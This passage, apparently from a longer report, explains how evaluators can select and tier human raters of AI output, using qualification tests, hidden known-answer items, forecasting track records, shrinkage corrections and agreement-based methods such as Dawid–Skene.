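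The workers labelled pictures of cattle from farm cameras. In the easy task, they said whether a balloon-like object (the membranes that appear before a calf is born) was visible behind a cow. In the hard task, they said whether one cow was mounting another. If not, they chose one of four labels based on how many cows there were and whether the cows were fully in view. Each task had its own qualification test, and candidates needed 8 out of 10 on the test for the easy task and 5 out of 7 on the test for the hard one.

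The experiment had six conditions. In four of them, workers who had passed either the easy or the hard test did either the easy or the hard task. In the other two, workers with Amazon's "Masters" badge did one of the tasks without taking a test. Amazon awards this badge to workers it considers good but doesn't publish clear criteria. Morinaga and colleagues also recruited unfiltered workers for each task as a baseline. Three workers labelled each picture, and the researchers combined their answers, giving more weight to workers who seemed more reliable.

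| How workers qualified | Accuracy on the easy task | Accuracy on the hard task |
|---|---|---|
| no filter | 91.3% | 64.5% |
| Masters badge | 94.4% | 52.8% |
| easy test | 93.2% | 71.7% |
| hard test | 96.4% | 76.1% |

The hard test selected better workers for both tasks. Compared with no filter, it cut errors by more than half on the easy task and by about a third on the hard one. This may be partly because it offers five options per picture instead of two, which makes it harder to pass by guessing. On the easy task, workers with the Masters badge did slightly better than those who passed the easy test. On the hard task, they did worse than unfiltered workers, and 23 percentage points worse than those who passed the hard test.

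These differences are statistically significant, but all the groups except one had only 16 to 40 workers, so a few unusually good or careless people could have changed a result. Both tasks also used the same kind of picture, so the experiment does not show that a test in one field can select raters for another. It is still useful in practice because it suggests that an evaluator who can run only one test for several related tasks should probably base it on the hardest of them.

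### Diligence on the day

Morinaga and colleagues had expected each test to work best for its own task, but the hard test worked best for both. They suggest that tests may partly measure how diligently people answer questions, whatever the subject. This could be an argument against testing. If people pass because they are good at tests and took care for half an hour, their result may be a weak predictor of how they will rate outputs for the next six months.

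Diligence is a large part of what a rater needs, though, and it can be scarce. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), researchers spent almost £800 on crowd workers to judge summaries. They filtered participants beforehand, ran several pilots and offered a bonus for passing an attention check that was meant to be easy to notice, but only 24% passed. They concluded that crowd workers are unsuitable for tasks with long texts and subjective judgments. A test that only identified the careful quarter of such a pool would be well worth running, because someone who skims will approve a fluent wrong answer however much they know.

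Diligence also seems to last. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) studied nine million labels by Mechanical Turk workers, some of whom had repeated the same task for weeks or months. The quality of each worker's labels was very stable, and the researchers could predict it over the long term from the first five tasks. They also experimented with varying the quality required of workers. Workers above the threshold carried on at their usual level, and those below it tended to leave. Workers did not seem to adjust their effort to the pass mark, though one would expect them to if a test mainly rewarded a special effort.

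This evidence comes from short, repetitive tasks. Judging long answers on changing subjects is more tiring. Seven of the 19 workers who began Zhang and colleagues' one-hour endurance task quit. An evaluator hiring people to judge long answers should make the test long enough for tired candidates to start making mistakes, and should score the later answers as well as the early ones.

A closed-book theory exam like D2VBench's favours people who revise well. Exam technique helps less on a test made of real model outputs, because doing well on it takes much the same skill as the job.

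Candidates know that someone is scoring them, however, whereas Hata and colleagues made their predictions from ordinary paid tasks. If an evaluator suspects that raters relax after they pass, hiding items with known answers in the work makes more sense than a second test, which would have the same weakness.

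## The case for known-answer items hidden in the work

Because raters can't tell known-answer items from the rest of their work, their scores on these items reflect how they usually work, including when they are bored or hurried, rather than the effort people make for a test. One of the 12 workers who passed Zhang and colleagues' screening may have been skimming the articles, and a few known-answer items in the later work would probably have shown whether this was so.

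Calibration items also let an evaluator keep testing admitted raters while they do useful work, and move them between tiers as they improve, tire or lose interest. Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich (2014) applied this principle in *Quizz*, an online quiz that assessed what its users knew while collecting new answers from them.

### Quality over a long run of work

Some of the best evidence comes from *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021), in which Mechanical Turk workers drew a box around every face in a photograph. Each photograph had 1 to 14 faces, and all the workers had already qualified for this kind of task. The researchers scored each box from 0 to 100 by how closely it overlapped the correct one, and gave a missed face 0.

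Without known-answer items, the average score was 73.7. The researchers tried paying by the number of faces, adding a bonus afterwards, splitting photographs into smaller jobs and letting workers build on each other's boxes. None of these changes raised the score, and most lowered it. Then the researchers made one photograph in five a known-answer item and showed workers their mistakes on it as soon as they submitted it, and the average rose to 75.5.

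Putting all the known-answer items at the start gave the same average quality. But quality fell as that group did more photographs, and the same happened in the group with no known-answer items. It held steady in the group that kept seeing them. This fits the idea that an opening test can't prevent later fatigue or carelessness. However, many workers left early when they saw known-answer items, so the steadier quality may partly reflect who stayed. That would still help an evaluator, but it wouldn't show that individual workers had kept up their effort.

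### From building an item to changing a tier

An evaluator first collects outputs from the model the raters are judging. About half should be right and half wrong, for the same reason as in a qualification test. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite an experiment by Le and colleagues on judging search results, in which workers did best when the training items were spread evenly across the possible labels.

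Next, people who have not seen the intended verdicts should work them out independently, using means that the raters lack, such as running the code or looking up the dose. For panels of scientific experts, *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) recommends a dry run with one or two specialists, who then can't join the panel because they have seen the questions.

The evaluator then mixes the items into the work at irregular intervals, in the same format as the rest. It makes sense to use more of them early, when the evaluator knows little about a rater. In one version of the face experiment, the known-answer photographs came at positions 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, then once every twenty photographs after the fiftieth. Over 100 photographs, this schedule used 11 known-answer photographs instead of 20, and the average score was 75.7, about the same as before.

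The evaluator should again report the false approval rate separately from the overall score. Recent items should count for more than old ones, because otherwise a rater who has become careless can keep a good score from earlier work.

Feedback on known-answer items teaches raters what the evaluator wants and lets them object if the key is wrong. But Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves (2021) point out in *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* that it can also bias raters towards the examples they have seen. Feedback can even defeat the purpose of a novice tier. If novices stand in for ordinary users who might believe a wrong answer, correcting them every few items makes them less like those users. An evaluator who wants to know how persuasive a model's errors are should withhold feedback from that tier.

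The last step is to promote or demote workers. In the final version of the face experiment, a banner showed workers their running accuracy and their tier, and those who scored well enough earned a bonus. Anyone who failed a known-answer item immediately got another. After three failures in a row, the system blocked workers whose average on those items was below the minimum. This design is efficient because it gives extra items only to people whose work is in doubt. The average score rose to 79.3, although blocking the weakest workers may account for part of the gain. An earlier version that offered bonuses without tiers did no better than one that only gave warnings.

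An evaluator of AI output might move a failing expert down a tier rather than block them. The verdicts the expert has given since their last good score then also need to be rechecked.

### Planting errors with software

Skilled people need a long time to find a model's natural errors and prove that they are errors. Hettiachchi and colleagues point to a faster method by Oleson and colleagues, called programmatic gold, in which software creates each item by taking an output known to be right and adding an error of a chosen type. It might change 5 mg to 50 mg in a medical answer, reverse an inequality in a proof, or delete the line of a program that handles an empty list. The person testing the raters then knows where the output is wrong and why.

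Planting a single error in a good answer is a suitable test for raters of AI output because models often make one mistake in an otherwise fluent and correct answer. The evaluator can also give the original to some raters and the altered version to others. If 90% of a tier approve the original and 80% approve the altered version, the small gap shows that few of those raters notice the error, however confident their comments sound. Scores can also be broken down by type of error. A rater who catches nine out of ten wrong numbers but only three out of ten invented citations could be classed as an expert in checking calculations and a novice in checking sources.

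Planted errors have weaknesses of their own. Some do no harm, as when the software changes a number that the program being rated never uses, so people have to check the altered version as well as the original. Others are too easy to spot. If the answer now recommends 50 mg but the daily total in the next sentence still assumes 5 mg, a rater with no medical knowledge can spot the mismatch. A model's own mistake often carries through the rest of the answer, and the evaluator can imitate this by having a model rewrite everything after the altered step. Keeping some natural errors in the mix also helps keep raters from learning to look only for the kinds that software plants.

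### The square-root rule

Every calibration item takes time from the real work. A common rule of thumb is to use about the square root of the number of ratings a worker gives. Someone who gives 400 ratings would see about 20 calibration items, or 5% of the total, and someone who gives 100 would see about 10, or 10%.

The rule comes from Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, who were solving a different problem from sorting raters into tiers. Their workers estimate quantities, such as prices. Each worker has a fixed bias, which makes all their estimates too high or too low by the same amount, and adds random noise with variance σ². Each worker gives ℓ estimates, of which *k* are on control items. The evaluator works out the worker's bias from the control items and subtracts it from the other estimates. The evaluator then averages the corrected estimates of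 the *r* workers who judged each real item. The expected squared error of that average is

(σ²/*r*) × (1 + 1/*k*).

The 1/*k* term is the error added by not knowing the biases exactly. More control items reduce it but leave fewer estimates for each real item, because *r* is proportional to ℓ − *k*. The total error is smallest when *k* = √(ℓ + 1) − 1, which is close to √ℓ. For 400 labels, this gives 19 control items.

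The exact number of control items makes little difference. By the same formula, using 10 instead of 19 raises the error by about 2%, and using 40 raises it by about 3%.

The rule applies to numerical estimates, but many raters of AI output only mark it right or wrong. The rule also assumes that every worker answers the same number of items, that the evaluator assigns the items at random, and that workers differ only in bias. If workers instead differ only in how noisy their answers are, the best number of known-answer items is nearer √(2ℓ), or about 28 for 400 labels. If they differ in both, it is nearer √(3ℓ), or about 35.

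The evaluator must also score workers on the control items alone. A method that also uses their answers to the real items needs fewer control items, roughly the number of labels per worker divided by the square root of the number of real items. With 400 labels per worker and 10,000 real items, it needs four. But this saving depends on the right model of the workers. When Liu and colleagues simulated biased workers and analysed them as if they had no bias, the best number of control items rose to almost half of all the labels.

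They also tried the rule on real data. It fitted well when 386 people predicted the point difference in American football games. When 155 students guessed the prices of household goods, the best number of control items was higher than the rule predicted, though following the rule would have reduced accuracy only slightly.

The biggest problem for an evaluator is that Liu and colleagues minimised the error in the pooled answer, not in each worker's score. Under their square-root rule, someone who gives 25 ratings would get only five calibration items, which is too few to place a rater in a tier. Even with 20 items, of which half are wrong, the false approval rate is based on only ten verdicts. The square root is a reasonable number of items for checking raters whose tier is already fairly clear. For a first placement, the number should depend on how much harm a misclassification would do,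 regardless of how much other work the rater does.

### Cooke's classical model

An evaluator can also use known-answer items to decide how much each person's judgment should count. The best-known method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. It is a form of structured expert judgment, which uses formal procedures to ask experts about quantities that nobody has been able to measure. Analysts have used it on nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

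The experts answer the questions of interest and also some seed questions from their field, to which the analysts know the answers or soon will. For each question, an expert gives three numbers that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Hanea and Nane describe how the analysts turn these numbers into two scores.

The calibration score measures whether the expert's ranges are right as often as they should be. The three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values in the long run. Call these shares *p*₁ to *p*₄, and call the shares that an expert actually achieves on *M* seed questions *s*₁ to *s*₄. The analysts calculate

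2*M* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ),

which is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The calibration score is the probability of getting a result at least this large by chance if the expert's ranges were sound, which the analysts read from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

The information score is higher when an expert's answers are more precise. Always answering "between 1% and 99%" is safe but useless, so the analysts measure how far the expert's answers concentrate probability compared with spreading it evenly over all possible values. They calculate Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ) for each question, where *r*ᵢ is the fraction of the possible range that each interval covers, and average the results.

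They then multiply the two scores and weight each expert in proportion to the product. Experts whose calibration is below a cutoff get no weight. In the example below, which adapts some of Hanea and Nane's figures, three experts have answered ten seed questions about percentages, and the cutoff is 0.05.

| Expert | True values in each interval | Calibration | Typical low, middle and high answers | Information | Product | Weight |
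|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 30, 50, 70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 50% |
| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 40, 50, 60 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 50% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 46, 50, 54 | 1.96 | 0.004 | 0% |

B is less well calibrated than A but gives ranges half as wide, so the two get equal weight. C gives the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true values fell outside them, when only about one should have. C's weight would have been under 1% even without the cutoff.

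Hanea and Nane regard the calibration scores of both A and B as good despite the gap between them, because with ten questions a small change in where the true values fall can change the score a lot. The original advice was to use eight to ten seed questions, but they recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 questions of interest.

### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

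An alternative is to give every expert the same weight, which needs no seed questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, compared the two approaches in 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. They set performance weights using about 80% of the seed questions in each study, tested them on the rest and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

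Holding back some of the questions makes the test stricter. Colson and Cooke (2017) had earlier analysed 33 of these studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. Performance weights did better in 32 of them when the same questions were used to set and test the weights, but in only 26 when the test used other questions.

The 42 out of 49 result is a little less impressive than it sounds, because success was measured by the product of calibration and information, which the weights are designed to favour. On new questions, performance weights gave slightly worse calibration than equal weights (0.43 compared with 0.54) and scored higher overall because their ranges were narrower. Cooke and colleagues also looked at single best estimates, which neither calibration nor information measures directly. Their ratios imply that errors were about 12% smaller with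 performance weights than with equal weights, but this comparison used the same questions that were used to set the weights.

The researchers have stronger evidence that experts differ by more than luck. If the differences were luck, shuffling answers among a panel's members would have little effect on the panel's average calibration score. They shuffled each panel 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions, while luck alone would produce two or three such studies. The researchers estimate that luck alone might still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

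Researchers can know that experts differ without knowing who is best. One of the studies, on ice sheets, had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. The researchers calculated the experts' weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out. Huang, Broomell and Golman explain in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd* that equal weights can perform better because weights estimated from a small sample are unstable. An evaluator with a dozen calibration items per rater would therefore do better to sort people into broad tiers than to rank them.

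The classical model also does not fit well when experts approve or reject outputs. Hanea and Nane mention a version for yes-or-no events, but analysts have rarely used it, and it needs many more seed questions. The standard version would fit better if experts estimated a quantity, such as the percentage of a model's legal answers that contain a serious error.

### When the items mislead

Evaluators like items with clear answers, and these tend to be easy. Hettiachchi and colleagues left out photographs with cartoon characters or statues, so that nobody could dispute what counted as a face. That was reasonable for an experiment, but raters of AI output face many disputable cases. So a rater could score 95% on the calibration items and still approve many of the errors that matter.

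The best remedy is to take a random sample of the real work and do whatever work is needed to establish the answers, keeping the hard items and dropping only those that nobody can settle. If raters spend two minutes on a calibration item and five on an ordinary one, the calibration items are probably too easy. Hanea and Nane add that seed questions should have exactly the same format as the real ones and require reasoning rather than remembered facts. They cite a couple of studies in which experts who did well at one type of estimate tended to do worse at another.

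An evaluator who wants to compare raters also needs to give them items of similar difficulty. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, analysed 6,761 expert forecasts and found that the questions accounted for more of the variation than the experts did. A rater who scores 70% on one set of items may therefore be better than a colleague who scores 80% on another. The simplest solution is to give everyone in a field the same items, in a different order.

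Errors in the answer key are a more serious problem, because they penalise good raters most. Suppose the key is wrong on 10% of items and each verdict is either right or wrong. A rater who is right 95% of the time will match the key on 86% of items, and one who is right 70% of the time will match it on 66%. The gap shrinks from 25 points to 20. This assumes that the key's errors are independent of the raters' errors, which is optimistic, because an answer plausible enough to fool the person who wrote the key will fool many raters too. Even careful people make such errors, as Sakai and colleagues did in their own labels.

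An evaluator can find many of these errors by letting raters contest results, which requires giving them feedback. Reviewing any item on which top-tier raters do worse than the others also helps. The reviewer should rerun the code or recheck the source instead of counting votes, or the answer key will gradually become a record of what most raters believe. After each correction, the evaluator should rescore everyone who judged the item, including raters already demoted.

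Raters may also recognise the items, especially when the pool is small. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that workers can flag known-answer items to one another through browser plugins. Even raters who aren't trying to game the check will remember an odd question when they see it again. An evaluator can show each rater an item only once, retire items after giving feedback on them, and use programmatic gold to make new ones. Items also need to come from the current model, because an answer in the style of last year's model will stand out.

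Raters cannot recognise some test items because nobody knows the answers yet. Hanea and Nane observe that experts can often identify seed questions about the past, whereas questions about a report due next month look like the rest. Raters of AI output already judge some items like this in their normal work, such as a suggested bug fix that engineers have not yet tried or a forecast whose outcome is not yet known. The evaluator only has to keep the verdicts and check them once the answers are known.

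## The case for measured past accuracy

A rater's track record consists of past verdicts that the evaluator could later check. It is direct evidence of the skill the evaluator wants, because it shows how often the rater has told right outputs from wrong ones in real work. It can also cover far more items than a test. If a rater gives 50 verdicts a week and someone later checks a tenth of them by running the code or trying the fix, the record covers 260 items after a year, compared with 42 in one of Meta's rater tests for Llama 2. A record also doesn't depend on titles, so people without a degree can reach the top tier.

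The best-documented track records come from forecasting, where the answer arrives by a set date and usually leaves little to argue about.

### How the Good Judgment Project chose its superforecasters

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a tournament in which university groups competed to forecast world events. Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the winning group, the Good Judgment Project. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes its first two years. More than 2,200 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, took part in the first year. They gave probabilities for events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012, and could revise them until the question closed.

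The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a person gave and what happened. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Scores run from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst), and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question gives 0.5. Confident mistakes raise the score so much that forecasters do best by reporting what they believe.

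After the first year, in which 85 questions closed, the project chose the top five forecasters from each of its 12 experimental groups, based only on their rank at the end of the season. It called these 60 people superforecasters and put them in five teams of 12. The table gives average Brier scores from the second year, for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Group in the second year | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
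|---|---|---|---|
| working alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| ordinary teams, with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people working alone were in its last.

### How much of the lead was luck

People at the top of a leaderboard are usually both skilled and lucky. Their luck doesn't carry over, so their next scores should be closer to the average, an effect called regression to the mean. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that superforecasters kept up their accuracy two years in a row, with no sign of regression in the second year.

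Luck may still have played a part. The superforecasters now worked alongside other strong forecasters, and they made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. These changes could have hidden a fall in accuracy. To separate the effect of luck from the effect of these changes, the project would have had to leave some of its top performers where they were.

*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) provides a cleaner test by following 743 ordinary forecasters through both years, leaving out the elite teams. It identified the 100 best and 100 worst after the first 25 questions had closed, when people had attempted about 15 each. Although this record was fairly short, the two groups' scores stayed an average of 0.54 standard deviations apart over the remaining questions. Some of this gap may come from teamwork and training, which improved accuracy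 and which many people had in both years.

Correlations between forecasters' results in one year and the next give a rough idea of how much of a lead disappears. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a figure of 0.65 from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*. At that correlation, someone who finishes two standard deviations better than average can expect to finish about 1.3 better the next year, losing about a third of the lead. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) gives lower correlations, 0.37 and 0.44, for leaderboard ranks in later pairs of seasons, which imply a loss of more than half the lead.

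The fall is probably not due to luck alone, because people's skill and effort also change. When researchers randomly split each forecaster's questions into halves covering the same period, the scores on the two halves correlated at about 0.75, so a record seems to lose some of its value with age. But selection by past accuracy clearly worked better than chance. According to AI Impacts, about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, whereas luck alone would have kept only a few per cent of them at the top.

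### Correcting a score for luck

An evaluator can allow for luck before promoting a rater. Suppose the raters in a pool average 70%, and one of them scores 18 out of 20. The best estimate of that person's accuracy is below 90%, because high scorers are more likely than others to have had good luck. The evaluator can correct for this by adding imaginary items, answered at the pool's average rate, to the real ones. These represent the prior, which is what the evaluator believed about the rater before seeing the score. Adding 20 imaginary items, 14 right and 6 wrong, gives the rater 32 right out of 40, for an estimated accuracy of 80%.

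In general, for a rater with *s* right answers out of *n*, a pool average of *m* and a prior worth *k* items, the estimate is

(*s* + *km*) / (*n* + *k*).

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls every score towards the average. It pulls short records furthest:

| Record | Raw accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 18 out of 20 | 90% | 80% |
| 20 out of 20 | 100% | 85% |
| 180 out of 200 | 90% | 88% |

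A newcomer who gets 20 out of 20 ratings right has a higher raw score than a veteran who gets 180 out of 200 right. Correcting for the number of ratings puts the veteran ahead, and the corrected scores are a safer basis for filling a top tier.

The value of *k* depends on how much raters differ in skill. If they are nearly equal, most of the variation in scores is luck and *k* should be large. An evaluator can estimate *k* by splitting each rater's past items into two random halves and correlating the two scores across raters. With *h* items in each half and a correlation of *r*, *k* is about *h*(1 − *r*)/*r*. A prior worth 20 items therefore suits a pool in which scores on two sets of 20 items correlate at 0.5. In the forecasting data, halves averaging 21.5 questions correlated at 0.75, which gives a prior worth about seven questions. That is probably too small for most rating work, because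 a forecaster's score on one question can combine several carefully revised probabilities, while a rater often gives a single yes or no.

The false approval rate needs the same correction, usually a stronger one because it is based on fewer items. Suppose a rater approves 1 of 10 wrong outputs in a pool where the average is 40%. With a prior worth 10 wrong outputs, the estimate is 5 out of 20, or 25%. This is still better than the average, but much worse than the raw 10%.

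### High scorers against specialists

According to AI Impacts, the Good Judgment Project also beat a prediction market of intelligence analysts, who had access to classified information, by 25–30%. But the project combined many people's forecasts, so the margin doesn't show how much better a selected forecaster is than an analyst. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* describes one of the project's methods, which weighted people by past accuracy, expertise and psychological test results, and then made the combined forecast more extreme.

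*Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling* (Duggan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a phone app on which anyone could compete for small prizes by labelling ultrasound clips. Users said whether a clip showed no B-lines (bright streaks that are a sign of congestion in the lungs), separate ones or merged ones. The app scored them on some clips and showed them the answer straight afterwards. It counted a user's labels only while that user was right on at least 80% of their last 50 scored clips, and a new user needed at least 25 scored clips to qualify.

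Of 426 users, 114 qualified at some point. Medical experience helped but was neither necessary nor sufficient, since about 32% of the users who reported it qualified, compared with 23% of the others. The prizes totaled $1,100 for 99,238 verdicts, or about a cent per verdict.

Six specialists labelled the same 198 test clips, and their majority verdict served as the answer key. The researchers compared the average specialist with the majority verdict of the qualified users:

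| Majority view of the specialists | Clips | Average specialist | Pooled users |
|---|---|---|---|
| no B-lines | 138 | 91.5% | 99.3% |
| separate B-lines | 36 | 63.9% | 50.0% |
| merged B-lines | 24 | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| all clips | 198 | 85.0% | 87.9% |

The overall difference could easily be due to chance (*P* = 0.15). But the specialists had an advantage because each had a vote in the answer key. When Duggan and colleagues scored each specialist against the other five, the specialists' average fell to 80.8%. The users scored 87.4% on the same basis, and that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

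Much of the users' lead came from combining their verdicts. The researchers used about 41 per clip, although seven would have done nearly as well. Individually, the qualified users reached about 81%, close to the specialists' score with their own votes excluded. So an amateur whose accuracy had been measured was roughly as good as a single specialist on this narrow task, at least after practice with feedback.

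The results are less encouraging for clips with separate B-lines (the middle row of the table), where the pooled users matched the specialists' majority only half the time. Most of the clips in the test had no B-lines, so a user could score 70% by never reporting any. The difference from the average specialist on the 36 clips with separate B-lines could be due to chance, but these clips are the most relevant to evaluating AI output, because subtle mistakes in a mostly sound answer present a similar problem.

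*Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* describes a study that used the same app for skin images and also excluded people who did badly on images with known labels. A stated limitation is that the results come from a small set of carefully chosen, high-quality examples.

### People who can spot AI writing

The answer key for the ultrasound clips was based on specialists' opinions. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested how well people recognise AI writing. Their answer key was more reliable because they had generated half of the texts themselves. They asked freelancers to judge whether a person or an AI had written each of 60 articles. Thirty came from American newspapers and magazines, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the other 30 to the same headlines.

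The researchers started with five people of varied backgrounds. Four of them either never used chatbots or didn't use them for writing, and these four did little better than guessing. The fifth edited AI-written text every day and made almost no mistakes. The researchers then recruited four more people with experience similar to the fifth person's, and all four did nearly as well.

The four inexperienced readers falsely approved 43% of the AI articles, meaning they judged them to be human-written, while the five experienced readers falsely approved 7%. The inexperienced readers also mistook about half of the human articles for AI, compared with 3% for the experienced readers. Yet average confidence was similar, at 4.03 out of 5 for the inexperienced readers and 4.39 for the experienced ones, so an evaluator would have learned little about the readers' accuracy by asking how sure they were.

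The five experienced readers went on to judge four more sets of 60 articles without being told which of their answers were wrong. Their majority verdict was wrong on only one of the 300 articles. The researchers chose four of the five for their background rather than a past score, but they learned which background to look for from the first reader's score. That background was regular work with AI text, which degrees and licences don't record.

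The study is small, and recognising AI writing is a different task from recognising a wrong answer. It also shows that even a long record may not predict later accuracy if the outputs change. One of the five readers caught 84 of the 90 AI articles in the first three sets, but only 5 of 60 when the articles came from a newer model, o1-pro. That reader had relied too much on informal language as a sign of a human author. Shrinkage could not have predicted this drop, because it corrects for luck and not for changes in the outputs.

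### Why approval rates are a poor substitute

Online marketplaces already publish workers' approval rates, meaning the share of their past tasks that customers accepted. An approval rate is convenient for filtering workers, but it doesn't measure accuracy. The survey by Hettiachchi and colleagues gives filtering by approval rate as an example of a method that suits most kinds of task, provided the worker has a history.

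Customers usually hire workers because they don't have the answers, so they can't check most of what they accept. Suppose customers check 5% of answers, reject the wrong ones they find and accept everything else. A worker who is right 90% of the time gets an approval rate of 99.5%, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 98%, so a 30-point difference in accuracy produces only a 1.5-point difference in approval. A 99% approval cutoff would admit anyone who is right at least 80% of the time. If customers check only 1% of answers, even a worker who is always wrong reaches 99%.

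Approval of a rater's work, like approval of a model's output, doesn't show that it is correct. This may help explain why so many of Zhang and colleagues' candidates failed an attention check despite near-perfect approval rates. The rate also covers every kind of job the worker has done, so it may mostly reflect years of unrelated work, such as copying text from receipts. It can screen out people whose work customers often reject, but assigning a tier requires checking the rater's past verdicts against the right answers.

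### New raters

A new rater has no record, a difficulty known as the cold start. The correction for luck provides a starting estimate, because with no items it gives the pool's average. The evaluator can then count a qualification test or an early run of calibration items as the first entries in the record. In forecasting, Atanasov recalls in Scientific American, about twenty questions were enough to start giving better forecasters more weight.

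Credentials can also help set the starting estimate. If doctors in the pool have averaged 80% in the past, a new doctor can start with an assumed 16 right out of 20 instead of 14. After the doctor rates 200 real items, the 20 assumed ones make up only one-eleventh of the total, so the estimate depends mostly on the doctor's own record.

Short reasoning tests are another option. Atanasov and Himmelstein found a correlation of about 0.27 between such tests and forecasting accuracy, and two free tests predicted accuracy as well as a set that included paid ones. That correlation accounts for only about 7% of the variation in accuracy between people. It might help an evaluator choose which applicants to try out from a long list, but it is much too weak to assign tiers.

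### Late and missing answers

The Good Judgment Project's questions stayed open for more than three months on average, and some for over a year. Atanasov and Himmelstein expect past accuracy to be the most useful measure in a company tournament whose questions resolve within weeks or months, but to add little in a tournament on existential risk whose questions run for up to a hundred years. The time needed to check a rater's judgment of AI output varies widely too. A test suite can check a bug fix in minutes, but the advice in a business plan may take years to prove right or wrong, and by then the developer will have replaced the model. Methods that estimate skill without an answer key are most attractive for these slow items.

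Some of a rater's judgments can never be checked against an outcome, and this happens more often when the rater rejects an output. If a rater rejects a bug fix, engineers probably won't use it, so nobody finds out whether it would have worked. A record based only on the outcomes of approved outputs can show false approvals but misses good outputs that the rater turned down. Someone who approves only the safest outputs would therefore have an almost spotless record. The evaluator can prevent this by having a random sample of rejected outputs checked too.

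### Raters who choose easy items

Raters who choose their own work can improve their records by picking easy items. Forecasters in the tournament could choose which questions to answer, so the researchers standardised the scores. For each question, they subtracted the average Brier score from the person's own score and divided by the standard deviation. For right-or-wrong verdicts, it is enough to subtract other raters' average accuracy on the same items. A rater who scores 70% on items where others average 55% is 15 points above average, and has done better than a rater who scores 92% on items where others average 90%, who is 2 points above.

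The tournament's leaderboard gave forecasters a middling score for each question they skipped, based on the scores of others in the same group, so nobody could gain much by avoiding a hard question that everyone else had got wrong. The choice of questions may still have affected scores. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that people who answered more questions had somewhat worse standardised scores, perhaps because those who answered fewer kept to subjects they knew.

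Standardising can also be unfair. If only the best raters attempt the hardest items, each is compared with other strong raters and may look average. Item response models, which exam designers use, deal with this by estimating each item's difficulty and each person's skill together. They work best when most people have answered most of the items, which was not the case in the tournament. An evaluator of AI output can usually solve the problem more easily by assigning items within a field at random instead of letting raters choose.

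## The case for inferring skill from agreement

If several raters judge the same outputs, an evaluator without an answer key can learn something about the raters' skill from their verdicts. Skilled raters tend to reach the right verdict and therefore agree with one another. Someone who clicks at random agrees with the others only by chance.

Agreement has several advantages over a test or a track record. It measures raters on the real work, including the hardest items and those whose outcomes won't be known for years. It gives results as soon as a few raters have judged the same outputs. It also needs no calibration items, which raters might recognise. The main drawback is duplicated work, since judging one output five times takes as much work as judging five outputs once.

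The best-known method comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records even when nobody knows the true answers.

### The Dawid–Skene method

The method starts with a rough guess at the answers and improves it in a loop. The researchers behind *DAiSEE* (2016), a set of video clips labelled for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration, used it to settle on a label for each clip. The steps are:

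1. Guess the answer to each item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's verdicts with the guesses to estimate that rater's error rates.
3. Guess the answers again, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

In this invented example, five raters approve (✓) or reject (✗) ten outputs.

| Output | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
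|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 2 | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| 3 | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| 4 | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| 5 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 6 | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
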